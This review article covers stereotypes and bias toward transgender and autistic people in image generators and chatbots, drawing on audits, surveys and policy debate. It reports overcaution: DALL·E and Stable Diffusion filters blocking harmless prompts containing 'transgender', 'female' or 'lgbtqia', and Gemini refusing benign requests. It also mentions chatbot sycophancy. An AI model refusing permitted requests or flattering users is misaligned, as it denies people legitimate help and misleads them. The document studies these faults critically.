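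Some respondents had concerns about retraining on curated pictures, the most popular option. Some worried about the safety of gathering labelled pictures of transgender people, and some feared that others would build a system to recognize transgender people. Retraining therefore carries a risk that ignoring a word does not. The respondents were mostly white, and all knew something about AI. None of the four interviewees was a transgender woman, the group whose portrayal had particularly troubled the researchers.

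### Pictures of autistic people

In *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer image generators portray autism better than older ones. They wrote 53 prompts, some about autistic people in everyday situations and some about autism as an idea. They made control prompts by deleting "autistic" or replacing "autism" with "neurotypicality". They ran the autism prompts on an earlier and a later set of models, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and the controls on the later set only.

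Coders checked each image for ten stereotypes: a child, a white person, a male, puzzle pieces, the color blue, an altered brain or head, isolation, medical themes, negative or absent emotion, and a solitary "nerd". An image's score is the number of these stereotypes it contains. The table shows the average scores for the autism prompts.

| Earlier model | Later model | Earlier score | Later score |
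|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (April 2024) | DALL·E 3 (August 2025) | 2.91 | 3.53 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | Midjourney 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| SDXL | FLUX.1 Pro | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| Janus-Pro (VL2) | Janus-Pro (VL3) | 3.36 | 3.28 |

The overall average supports Wodziński and colleagues' conclusion that the level of stereotyping did not change, but their statistical tests show a significant improvement for Stable Diffusion and a small, significant deterioration for DALL·E. The other three differences could be due to chance. FLUX and SDXL come from different companies, so that row doesn't compare two versions of one model. The scores are also not entirely reliable, since the researchers give 4.15 as Midjourney's score in one passage and as FLUX's in another.

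The people in the pictures remained mostly white, young and male, with 281 male figures and 86 female ones. That is close to the ratio in clinical diagnoses, which Wodziński and colleagues consider biased because clinicians overlook autistic women. Many figures were alone or busy with objects, while people in the control images interacted more often. But the most common additional motif changed in some models, and in DALL·E's images it went from the color blue, which many people associate with Autism Speaks, to negative emotion. Medical themes were almost absent, although clinical writing is prominent in the text that language models learn from.

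The control images scored significantly lower for all five later models. Some of that gap was inevitable, because puzzle pieces are a symbol of autism and wouldn't be expected in a picture of "a person". The abstract prompts also inflate the scores, because autism itself can't be photographed and a model prompted to visualize it will use a symbol. The gaps in age, sex and sociability are better evidence of bias, because those features could appear in any picture of a person.

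One prompt asked for autism without a puzzle theme, but every model except Janus drew puzzle pieces. The researchers suggest that the strong association with "puzzle" outweighed the word "without". If they are right, users can't reliably remove a stereotype by asking the model to avoid it.

*Beyond White, Boy, and Blue* combines a count of such features with a visual discourse analysis, which interprets what the setting and symbols in a picture imply about its subject. Its 48 Midjourney images contained 51 figures, all white and almost all male in appearance. Many were children, and puzzle pieces were common. The figures looked sad and usually had no connection with the world around them. Some pictures suggested violence, and others used decaying bodies to present autism as a kind of death. A count alone would miss this presentation of autism as death, because it can record both a decaying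 figure and a bored teenager simply as negative emotion.

Jeremy Davis, a disability advocate, got a similar result in an informal test. Davis asked an image generator 148 times for lifelike pictures of "an autistic person", and Daily Dot reports that all but two showed white men. Davis asked for photographs, so the lack of variety doesn't depend on abstract prompts.

### Conditions without visible signs

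There is much less evidence on other forms of neurodivergence. The closest comes from *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, for which Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with SDXL and DALL·E 3 in July 2025. They had no prompts about autism or ADHD, but they compared disabilities that have visible signs with conditions that don't.

When the prompt mentioned only "a disability", both SDXL and DALL·E 3 produced pictures most similar to those for "mobility impairment". The pictures were less similar to those for blindness and deafness, especially in SDXL. A user who wants a picture of someone with an invisible disability would therefore have to name the disability. But three human judges rated pictures of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder as more negative than pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had impaired mobility in 46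 of 48 comparisons for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. Some gloom is fair because depression involves low mood, but people with these conditions are not always gloomy or in dark rooms.

Which model was rated more negative also depended on the scoring method. A program that described each picture's overall mood described 99% of SDXL's pictures of these conditions as negative, compared with 88% of DALL·E 3's. But the human judges thought DALL·E 3's were more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons. Tian and colleagues explain that the program relied on obvious cues such as facial expressions, while people also noticed the dim backgrounds and isolated figures. However, the judges did not agree closely with one another, and none of them was disabled.

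OpenAI had put more work into making DALL·E 3's pictures diverse and inoffensive. Tian and colleagues suggest that this work may have made the stereotypes worse by adding exaggerated detail. But the two models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

### Captions that name only the exception

The way people caption pictures could produce many of these results. Someone who posts a photograph of a transgender woman at her desk will probably caption it "woman at her desk". Captions are more likely to include the word "transgender" when being transgender is the subject, as in pictures of protesters with flags, news photographs and pornography. The training data contains many pictures of transgender people in ordinary life, but their captions don't use the word, so the model learns it mostly from pictures of protests, news stories and pornography.

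Ungless and colleagues also point out that nearly everyone in the pictures without a stated gender identity is cisgender, yet the captions hardly ever use that word. That would explain why adding it to prompts also changed the generated pictures. Captions that mention autism probably come disproportionately from awareness campaigns and articles about children, which would explain why the generated pictures showed puzzle pieces and boys.

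None of these studies tested this explanation by searching the training captions, which would have been impossible for DALL·E and Midjourney because their developers keep the data secret. If the explanation is correct, adding pictures of transgender people cooking or waiting for a bus would weaken the link between "transgender" and flags, whereas adding more pictures of Pride marches would strengthen it. The everyday pictures would help only if their captions identified the people as transgender, and some of the survey's respondents were worried about this kind of labelling.

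### Filters that treat identity words as sexual

Ungless and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 for portraits of a smiling person stroking a dog. It refused several prompts that described the person as "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted "man", "woman" and "person". The researchers think the filter reacted to "stroking" combined with a gender identity term. Toxicity classifiers for text make a similar mistake.

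Stable Diffusion's filter checked generated images rather than prompts, since the same prompt could produce three images and a black square in place of a blocked one. The term "transgender" triggered the filter more often than any other identity term. In one case, the prompt was for a transgender man at a corporate event. The black square doesn't show whether the filter blocked a harmless image of a man in a suit or the model drew him naked. The filter also let a number of pornographic images through.

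In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues studied 13 queer artists, at least five of them transgender or nonbinary, who used DALL·E 3 for five weeks in early 2024. The system rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts, or 19%. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted rejection from the words in each prompt. "Lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female" were among the words most associated with rejection, and "male" was among those most associated with acceptance.

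The words associated with rejected prompts also include "banana", "condensed" and "milk", which suggests that the list partly reflects individual art projects. One participant wrote 713 of the prompts, about a third, and many prompts were repeats. An audit would send the same prompt with and without "lgbtqia". The result for "female" is more convincing because several artists independently found it harder to get pictures of women past the filter, even for ordinary scenes.

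The artists complained of stereotypes and omissions in the accepted images. "A queer person" usually produced a young, thin person in rainbow clothing. One artist entered the single word "intimacy" as a prompt 24 times. The system refused five times and never produced a same-sex couple.

Queer Science Lab, a newsletter, reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused to draw "a queer person", although it also used DALL·E 3. The artists had used the model through a website that the researchers built, so Copilot's refusal probably came from an additional filter or instruction in that product. Test results for one product may therefore not hold for another that uses the same model.

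Filters that respond mainly to wording are still in use. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) reports that the Gemini and GPT image editors blocked fewer than a quarter of neutrally worded requests to edit violent or hateful pictures, and refused some harmless edits to safe pictures. The tests didn't include identity words, so it isn't known whether current filters still treat "transgender" as sexual.

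### Rewritten prompts and the withdrawn Gemini images

In DALL·E 3, as in some other products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, and the rewriting is sometimes visible. In Wodziński and colleagues' tests, DALL·E occasionally displayed a message that autism was a complex subject and that it would draw a different scene to avoid stereotypes. Some of those scenes still contained stereotypes. One of Taylor's artists asked for a tornado and got an image that also contained butterflies. The butterflies could have come from a rewriting step that makes prompts more cheerful, or from training the image model on people's ratings.

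Developers also use hidden corrections to make pictures of people more varied. Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024, three weeks after it added pictures of people to its Gemini app. Gemini had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called Gemini "woke" and that Google paused the feature.

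Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would show people of different ethnicities, but it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those about a particular historical group. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights or rewrote users' prompts, and a hidden instruction to vary ethnicity in every picture would produce the same soldiers.

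The aim was reasonable, and similar tuning could help with autism. If a user asks for "an autistic person" without other details, the system could vary age, sex and ethnicity, which would address three of Wodziński's ten stereotypes. It would have to avoid this variation when the user asks for a particular autistic boy, and varying these traits would not stop it from depicting autistic people as sad and isolated.

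Adding identity terms to prompts would work less well for transgender people, because it helps only if the model can already draw the group decently. If a developer had set Stable Diffusion 1.5 to add "transgender" to one in a hundred prompts for office workers, the model would have produced more images of offices with flags and bare torsos.

### Image and video models of 2026

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models: GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. (This is a different team from the one that simulated autistic students.) Each prompt described two people without saying which of them had a given trait or problem. The models turned the prompt into a photograph, a storyboard or a four-panel comic, and a researcher recorded whether the result followed a stereotype, reversed it or left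 it unclear which person was meant.

On average, 25.9% of the photographs followed the stereotype. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics, and the researchers conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. But with English prompts, the share of Nano Banana 2's pictures that followed the stereotype rose from 17% for photographs to 45% for comics, while the share that reversed it rose almost as much, from 10% to 36%. A photograph can show two people standing side by side, but a comic needs a plot, so the model has to decide who does what. Comics are therefore a better test, but they don't necessarily make a model more prejudiced.

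In the photographs, the models marked autism with headphones and mental illness with purple hair. Headphones are easier to justify, since many autistic people use them to block noise, and they are an improvement on puzzle pieces. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by *Wired* that found purple hair also marked queer people in pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney and the video generator Sora.

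The test had only ten disability prompts in each language, so it can't give a rate for autism. Other recent audits deal with men and women. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people at work with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and all four underrepresented women compared with US employment figures. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, found that models can draw the requested gender and still show the man working while the woman poses for the camera. Comparing posture and activity would also suit pictures of transgender and autistic people, because nobody has to guess who is transgender or autistic. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) presents the first measurement of associations with social groups in generated video. The 2023 study of transgender prompts still seems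 to have no counterpart for the image and video models of 2026.

### Identities that a face doesn't show

Gupta and Brown could process 8,000 pictures because software sorted the faces into men and women. Such software has no category for nonbinary people and can't tell whether a woman is transgender. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that sorting generated faces doesn't misgender anyone, because no real person is in the picture, so it is acceptable to count how many generated doctors look like men. But the software still can't count how many are transgender, so researchers can't measure whether a model leaves transgender people out of pictures of doctors, as they can for women. They can only test what a model generates when the prompt says that someone is transgender.

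The studies of named identities rely on people's judgments instead, which keeps the studies small and makes their results easy to influence. Wodziński's coders assessed the autism images and the controls in separate rounds, so they probably knew which were which, and a blank expression looks more like a symptom to someone who knows that the prompt contained "autistic". Mixing the two sets and hiding the prompts would reduce this problem, except for images where puzzle pieces made the subject obvious.

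Wodziński and colleagues also doubt that a picture can be recognizably autistic without using a stereotype. If it can't, a good picture of an autistic person may look exactly like one from a model that ignored the word "autistic". Respondents in the 2023 survey liked that kind of treatment least for their own identities. A single picture can't show whether the model ignored the word, but a story told over several panels might, because it can show an autistic character asking a friend to turn the music down and then staying at the party.

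## What transgender and neurodivergent users report and want

Controlled tests can show that a model treats two people differently, but not whether users notice or mind. Researchers have also asked transgender and neurodivergent people directly. Many of those who distrust AI use it anyway, sometimes because they have nobody else to ask.

### Harms that transgender people named

Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, compiled a list of ways language models might harm transgender and nonbinary people. They first tried prompts on Gemini and ChatGPT, read a transgender forum on Reddit and searched a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then surveyed transgender and nonbinary adults in the United States and held five workshops with 20 experts, all transgender or nonbinary, who worked in fields such as advocacy, research and support services.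 The paper reports 120 survey respondents, but its appendix lists 110 who finished the first part and 104 who finished the second.

The resulting toolkit, called T3, sorts the harms into five classes.

| Class of harm | Example | Where the example comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A model refuses to write a story about two transgender women because it can't produce "sexually suggestive" text | The researchers' own prompts |
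| Interpersonal (harm to someone's safety or well-being) | A chatbot tells a user how to work out whether a woman is transgender | A respondent's fear |
| Quality of service (the system works worse for one group) | A model explains "transgender" to a five-year-old by describing a child who feels like a car | The researchers' own prompts |
| Social system (harm to a community or to society) | An answer repeats the unfounded statistic that transgender women of color have a life expectancy of 35 | Experts' fear |
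| Allocative | Someone loses access to healthcare, housing or a job because of what a model wrote | Experts' fear |

More than half of the harmful behaviors in T3 are representational, including refusals. One expert said refusing treats transgender people as "inherently controversial or taboo". When the researchers entered a request containing a slur, a model replied that it was not comfortable discussing transgender people. This reply is worse than an ordinary refusal because it doesn't correct the slur and suggests that transgender people are the problem.

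When the researchers asked a model for five plots for a play about "a transgender person called alex", all five were about Alex's identity, but none were when they removed the word "transgender". Participants also disliked stories that dwell on transgender people's suffering or present them as an inspiration to everyone else. A single plot about transition isn't harmful, but a model that rarely writes any other kind leaves out the rest of transgender people's lives, and someone who asks for only one story won't see the pattern.

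T3 is a list of possible harms, many of which were imagined. The survey asked respondents to imagine bad experiences and offered examples, and the workshops began with a board of harms the researchers had already found. Only 13 of 110 respondents (12%) reported a negative experience of their own with AI text on transgender topics, and another 31 were unsure. Ungless and colleagues conclude that such experiences are relatively rare, but only 31 respondents had ever seen such text. If all 13 were among them, 42% of the people who could have had a bad experience reported one.

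Most of the 31 people agreed that the text used their preferred language, but most also agreed that it contained common stereotypes and misconceptions. Scheuerman and colleagues found a similar mixture of support and subtler faults.

### What they wanted instead

In the second part of the survey, 104 people answered questions about how a model should behave. Fifty-nine said that a transgender character's transition should be the focus of the story less than half the time, and only five said more than half. The question followed an explanation that media portrayals of transgender people are often reductive. This probably led people to choose somewhat lower frequencies, but almost no one wanted a model that centers every plot on identity.

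Respondents also largely agreed on how often transgender characters should appear when a user doesn't ask for them. Eighty wanted them to appear as often as transgender people do in the population, 22 wanted more and two wanted fewer. They disagreed about how often stories about transgender people should mention discrimination, poverty or homelessness. Forty-seven wanted these mentioned as often as in other stories, 41 wanted more mentions, to reflect real life, and 16 wanted fewer. Training a model to write happier stories would therefore please some transgender readers but seem dishonest to others.

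Slurs were also divisive, because some transgender people use them about themselves. In one conversation from the public collection, a user who had been taking estrogen for six months said they didn't mind a particular slur, and the model kept reminding them that it was derogatory. Of the 104 respondents, 69 thought the model should, or probably should, repeat a slur where relevant if the user is clearly reclaiming it. Only 27 thought so if the user's intention is unclear. Respondents split evenly on whether a model should never produce a reclaimed slur.

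On disputed political questions, the survey offered four ways to answer:

| Topic | Refuse | Both sides, neutral | Both sides, endorsing the pro-transgender one | Pro-transgender side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bathrooms | 4 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Sports categories | 6 | 27 | 54 | 17 |
| Medical transition under 18 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 27 |
| Whether the rise in numbers is a fad | 6 | 20 | 46 | 32 |

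Refusal was the least popular choice on every topic, though a cautious developer might consider it the safest. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents wanted the model to stay neutral, and on sports they outnumbered those who wanted it to present only the pro-transgender side.

The workshop experts also voted on which harms developers should tackle first. Their priorities included contradicting users' hateful claims, showing a wider range of transgender people, not just thin, white ones, and preventing misinformation, especially unsafe medical advice. They also wanted models to stop repeating political propaganda and to stop framing transgender people's rights as a debate.

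### Attitudes toward AI in general

Six of the survey's 110 respondents thought language models had a positive effect overall on transgender and nonbinary people, while 26 thought the effect was negative. Asked about the future, 15 expected a positive effect and 37 a negative one.

A larger survey compared such attitudes across groups. In *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, Haimson (2025) explains that his team added extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority respondents to a nationally representative US sample. The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the total as 742 and calls the whole survey nationally representative, though only part of the sample was. The team needed the extra respondents because an ordinary sample of that size would include only a handful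 of transgender people. The questions covered whether respondents viewed AI positively, expected it to improve their lives or work, and planned to use it.

Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender respondents were more negative than cisgender ones, and disabled respondents were more negative than nondisabled ones, particularly if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), an article on a regional news site, reports average scores on a seven-point scale of 3.84 for nonbinary people, 4.12 for transgender people, 4.96 for women and 5.32 for men. If those figures are right, the average transgender respondent was close to the scale's midpoint of 4, so "more negative" here means less enthusiastic than other Americans, not hostile.

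Haimson links these attitudes to the harm AI has done, such as facial recognition software that misclassifies transgender people. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, he also suggests that AI sorts things into categories, which many nonbinary people reject. Both explanations are plausible, but a history of harm doesn't reliably produce distrust. Black respondents were more positive about AI than white ones, despite ample evidence of racial bias in AI systems. The survey asked about AI in general, so a low score could reflect dislike of police cameras or hiring software rather than chatbots.

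Some objections are to how a model is trained, regardless of what it produces. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studies queer artists in the United States who refuse to use generative AI, and the artist quoted in its title objects to training on their work. Less stereotyped pictures wouldn't resolve that objection, which is also an obstacle for developers who hope to fix the stereotypes by collecting more work by queer people.

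### Why transgender people use chatbots anyway

In August and September 2026, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues asked 73 people, 21 of them transgender, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice (*I had nobody to turn to*, 2026). Only a third of the transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. Yet 61.9% of the transgender respondents used one at least daily, so heavy use is poor evidence that people are satisfied.

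Many respondents turned to a chatbot because the alternatives were worse or too expensive. One, who was considering identifying as nonbinary, lived in a rural, religious area and expected better information from a chatbot than from anyone nearby. A transgender man taking testosterone wanted a summary because websites disagreed about when certain physical changes would occur. While still hiding their identity from friends, another respondent had asked how transition might affect their sexual orientation. On the Reddit forum that Ungless and colleagues read, people described more practical uses, such as drafting a letter to come out to their parents or rehearsing the conversation.

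Several respondents thought chatbots were less biased than the people they knew. They may be right, but a chatbot can be less biased than hostile people and still be very biased. Users also can't check a chatbot's impartiality by asking it, since the models in the clinic queue test generated assurances of equal treatment and then ranked patients by gender identity.

The same feature of a chatbot could attract one respondent and repel another. A chatbot won't repeat a conversation to the user's family, but a company receives it. One man who otherwise liked chatbots hid his gender identity from them because he feared the government might be tracking transgender people. Respondents also disagreed about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A nonbinary transgender respondent valued a chatbot's affirmation because they had found even LGBTQ+ resources discouraging and sometimes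 transphobic. Another nonbinary respondent warned that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear" and may never question harmful habits. Training a model to challenge its users more would address this concern but take away some of the affirmation that the other respondent valued.

### Why autistic people use chatbots, and whether the advice is good

Autistic people give similar reasons for using language models. Wohn and colleagues summarize earlier studies, including those by Carik, Choi, Jang and their colleagues, in which autistic people used the models for things such as managing their time, exploring their interests and getting advice about relationships. Many value the advice because they see AI as objective and non-judgmental. But people in the Carik and Choi studies complained that models misrepresent autistic perspectives or treat autism as a pathology.

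Carik and Choi both found that some users felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice. Other participants in Choi's study worried that disclosing it would lead a model to stigmatize them, or that a data leak would expose them. The worry about stigma is reasonable. Wohn and colleagues cite a test in which a user wrote "I'm an autistic dad" and the model replied, "I'm sorry to hear that."

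Jang and colleagues (2024) had autistic participants ask a chatbot and a person working with the researchers for advice about communication at work. The participants preferred the chatbot because it was convenient, gave structured answers and had an "earnest" tone, though some found that it jumped to wrong conclusions about them. But qualified practitioners thought that some of the chatbot's advice could mislead or harm the participants, and that it often assumed a neurotypical point of view.

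The two groups were judging different things, so both may be right. It is useful to get a clear list of steps late at night, without trying anyone's patience, even if one of the steps is bad. But the person asking may not recognize the bad step, since someone who already knew how a manager would react to a blunt email would have less need to ask. The practitioners' opinion doesn't settle the question either, because professionals have often misjudged what autistic people need. But they objected that the advice was too neurotypical, and some of Wohn's autistic participants said the same about the answers they read. To find out who was right, researchers would have to follow the participants at work and see what happened when they took the advice.

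### AI and human explanations of ableist language

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) also compared AI with people, this time on ableist language, which expresses prejudice against disabled people. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different kind of disability, including autism. For each story, 15 to 18 people with that disability marked the sentences they found ableist, explained why and suggested corrections. The researchers merged these comments into one set of notes per story, and GPT-4o wrote its own set. Just over 100 other disabled people then read both sets, believing that AI had written both.

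Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. But preferences were evenly split on the explanations alone, and readers agreed with the two sets about equally often, so the overall result doesn't show that GPT-4o explained ableism better. Readers liked GPT-4o's notes for being consistent, concise and easy to read, but some found them sterile. Smith and colleagues also cite Phutane and colleagues, who called AI explanations of ableism "cold and condescending".

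The comparison was also unfair to the humans. GPT-4o drafted the merged explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited them under a rule that they keep conflicting comments. Readers complained that the human notes were wordy and that the corrections didn't always match the explanations, as one would expect from a text with more than a dozen authors. A single disabled editor might have written much better notes.

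The autistic participants often disagreed about what was ableist. Those who marked the autism story scored 0.18 out of 1 for agreement after correction for chance, and 0.46 on a measure that gives credit for ranking sentences in a similar order. One autistic reader saw nothing wrong with the story until they read the AI notes. Another thought that people who had not "lived in an autistic mind" had little right to make such rules. Each story had only about 15 readers, too few to establish whether autistic people in particular prefer AI notes.

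### How common these experiences are

None of these studies can establish how many transgender or neurodivergent users a chatbot has insulted, refused or helped. Apart from the representative part of Haimson's survey, the researchers recruited volunteers. Ungless and colleagues set quotas for gender and race and selected people with different levels of trust in AI. This widened the range of opinions, but the researchers' choices also partly determined how common each opinion was in the sample. Hobbs and colleagues used Prolific, a site that pays people to complete online surveys, and discarded 21 of 100 completed responses because they looked automated or careless. Of the remaining 79 respondents, 21 were transgender, so each one changes that group's percentages by almost five points.

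The samples are also mostly American or Western. Ungless's T3 survey and Haimson's survey covered only the United States, and 34 of the 35 people Ungless and colleagues surveyed about images in 2023 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. Hobbs's respondents lived in 17 countries, but the researchers excluded anyone who answered mainly in a language other than English. A transgender person in a country that criminalizes their identity might care far more about who can read their conversations with an AI than about the plot of a story it writes.

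Even a perfect sample of users would miss harms that they can't see. If a chatbot advises an autistic person to skip after-work drinks, that person doesn't know that it tells most other people to go. Because users see only their own answers, they may report too little bias. They may also report too much, for example by blaming prejudice for a made-up medical claim that the model would have given anyone.

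Surveys of transgender users also leave out what chatbots tell others about transgender people. Ungless and colleagues roughly estimated, using an automated method, that about a fifth of the prompts on transgender topics in the public collection were malicious or sexually explicit. Many other users were trying to argue with the model about transgender issues.

More than half of the T3 respondents identified as disabled, but the paper doesn't report their answers separately or count how many were neurodivergent. Researchers could learn more by recruiting a random sample of chatbot users, asking about both gender identity and neurodivergence, and getting permission to read their recent conversations. They could then rerun the users' requests without the disclosures of gender identity or neurodivergence to see which complaints involve different treatment.

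## The dispute over what an unbiased answer is

Transgender people who took the T3 survey disagreed about whether a chatbot should stay neutral on bathrooms or sports, and the wider public is more divided. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "biased" for several different faults. A chatbot can serve one user worse than another, get its facts wrong, contradict people's descriptions of themselves, or take a side on a question it should leave open. Correcting one of these faults can make another worse.

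### Four standards applied to three requests

Equal treatment, which audits measure, means that an answer doesn't get worse when only the person's identity changes. Factual accuracy means that an answer's claims are true and that it conveys how certain they are. Respect for self-description means accepting what people say about who they are, including their pronouns. Balance means presenting the main positions on a contested question fairly, without endorsing one. The table shows what each standard requires in three situations.

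| Standard | A user states their pronouns | A user asks about the evidence for youth gender medicine | An autistic user asks whether to go to a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | As few errors with "xe" as with "he" | The same evidence for a transgender teenager and a skeptical parent | The same advice as for anyone else, unless autism is a good reason to change it |
| Factual accuracy | Little to check | True claims about each treatment, with their certainty | True claims about autism, if the answer makes any |
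| Respect for self-description | Use the stated pronouns | Use the user's words for themselves | Believe what the user says they enjoy or find tiring |
| Balance | No obvious role | Fair arguments on each side of the policy debate | No obvious role |

Respecting users clearly means using the pronouns they state, and equal treatment appears to support the same rule. But a rule can apply to everyone and still serve people unequally. Using pronouns that match the sex recorded at birth is also a rule that applies to everyone, but it gives cisgender users what they want and misgenders transgender users. Someone who thinks "she" refers to sex will object that a model following the first rule is calling a man a woman, while someone who thinks it refers to gender identity will make the opposite complaint about the second. Testing a model can't settle this disagreement about what a word means. The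 practical question is easier when users want help with their own cover letters, because they decide what the letters say.

Accuracy matters most for youth gender medicine, which includes drugs that pause puberty and hormones such as testosterone and estrogen. In 2024 the Cass Review, an independent review of youth gender services in England, concluded that the evidence for these treatments was weak. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported access to them at the time. An accurate answer would report both positions and explain that "weak" evidence comes from studies that are too small, too short or too poorly controlled to support a confident estimate. A chatbot would be wrong to tell a parent that the treatments were proven or that they had been shown not to work.

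Even with a perfect summary of the studies, a family still has to decide about treatment. Some parents fear that their child will later regret treatment, and others fear what another two years of distress will do. How much weight each fear deserves is partly a question of values, so balance is appropriate there. Even choosing balanced wording is hard, since "gender-affirming care" and "sex-change treatment" each signal a position before the answer reports any evidence.

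Equal treatment on this topic is harder to check because chatbots can remember earlier conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five US states, who asked the same questions with memory on and off just before the November midterms. With memory on, answers shifted toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift came from what the answers emphasized, and explicit voting advice was very rare. The effect was tiny and the questions were about the election, but if answers about gender medicine shift in a similar way, a transgender teenager and a skeptical parent could each get an accurate answer that strengthens what they already believed.

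In the party example, requiring the same advice with or without the disclosure would be a mistake, because a disclosure can fairly change the advice as long as it doesn't outweigh what the user has said about parties.

### The case against balance

Sarah Kate Ellis, who heads the American LGBTQ advocacy organization GLAAD, writes in its *Build for Everyone* (June 2026) that "neutrality is no longer an option." She is asking companies to take deliberate steps to make their products safe, not demanding that every answer take her side. She objects to balance when she criticizes training data that "wrongfully positions" LGBTQ lives as "fringe" and equal rights as "controversial".

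The argument behind that complaint is stronger than the slogan. Nobody expects a chatbot to present both sides of whether left-handed people should be allowed to teach. But a language model learns what is controversial from how often people argue about it. If campaigners write thousands of articles attacking a small group, the model will treat that group as controversial whether or not the attacks have any merit. If it then gives "both sides", the amount of hostility has determined what counts as an open question.

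GLAAD also argues that inclusion makes answers more accurate for everyone. It cites researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who warn that a model that rigidly associates "woman" with "uterus" could give harmful advice to a transgender woman. The same model could also give bad advice to a cisgender woman who has had a hysterectomy.

GLAAD's best example is conversion "therapy", the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* reports that, according to GLAAD, Meta's Llama 4 recommended it in response to some queries. Major medical associations reject the practice as ineffective and harmful, so an answer that gave its supporters equal credibility would be inaccurate. But this example depends on strong evidence against one side, so it doesn't show that a chatbot should take a side on sports categories, where people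 who agree about the physiology still disagree about what is fair.

DeVito, who worked on the Quora study, makes a similar argument about medicine. She told Northeastern University that chatbots give people the false impression "that this is an issue with multiple sides" when "the science is actually really settled". She is particularly concerned about undecided people, since committed opponents are unlikely to ask a chatbot or believe its answer. She also thinks people who materially harm others shouldn't be able to excuse the harm as an opinion.

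She mentions evidence that patients report very high satisfaction with gender-affirming procedures. That is relevant to whether adults benefit from surgery, but it can't settle whether a 13-year-old should take puberty blockers, because the patients, the treatment and the alternatives are all different. "Settled" is too strong a word for youth medicine. Most respondents to the T3 survey also didn't go as far as she does, since only about a quarter wanted a chatbot to give only the pro-transgender side on this topic.

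Her claim about undecided people is more promising because researchers could test it. They could randomly assign undecided people to read a two-sided answer, a one-sided answer or a plain summary of the evidence, then measure their knowledge, their attitudes and their trust in the chatbot. A one-sided answer might persuade readers, or it might make them suspicious enough to turn to a worse source.

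### The US government's case against ideological design

In January 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for AI that is "free from ideological bias", according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. This is separate from the January order on "gender ideology" that Parks discusses. In July he followed it with "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and Michigan Public (2025) reports that he promised the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

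The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily find out about them.

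That last condition is the most persuasive part of the order. Users can't see the training behind an answer, so a developer who builds in a political judgment is steering people who never agreed to it. Disclosure also serves supporters of transgender rights, who would want to know if a company had instructed its chatbot to avoid the word "transgender". The exception for prompts also seems to cover stated pronouns, because a model that uses them is following the user's instruction.

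The order's examples of distortion include an image generator that altered historical figures and a model's answer that a user shouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. People who consider misgendering wrong can still find that answer absurd. It suggests that the model learned a rule in training but not how much the rule matters.

The order is much less neutral in its definition of DEI, which it lists as a dogma. The definition includes the "incorporation" of "transgenderism" into a model, but the order doesn't define "transgenderism", a word many transgender people reject because it makes them sound like a movement. On a literal reading, a model that explains nonbinary identity sympathetically could violate the order's demand for neutrality, while a model that denies nonbinary people exist might not, although both take a position.

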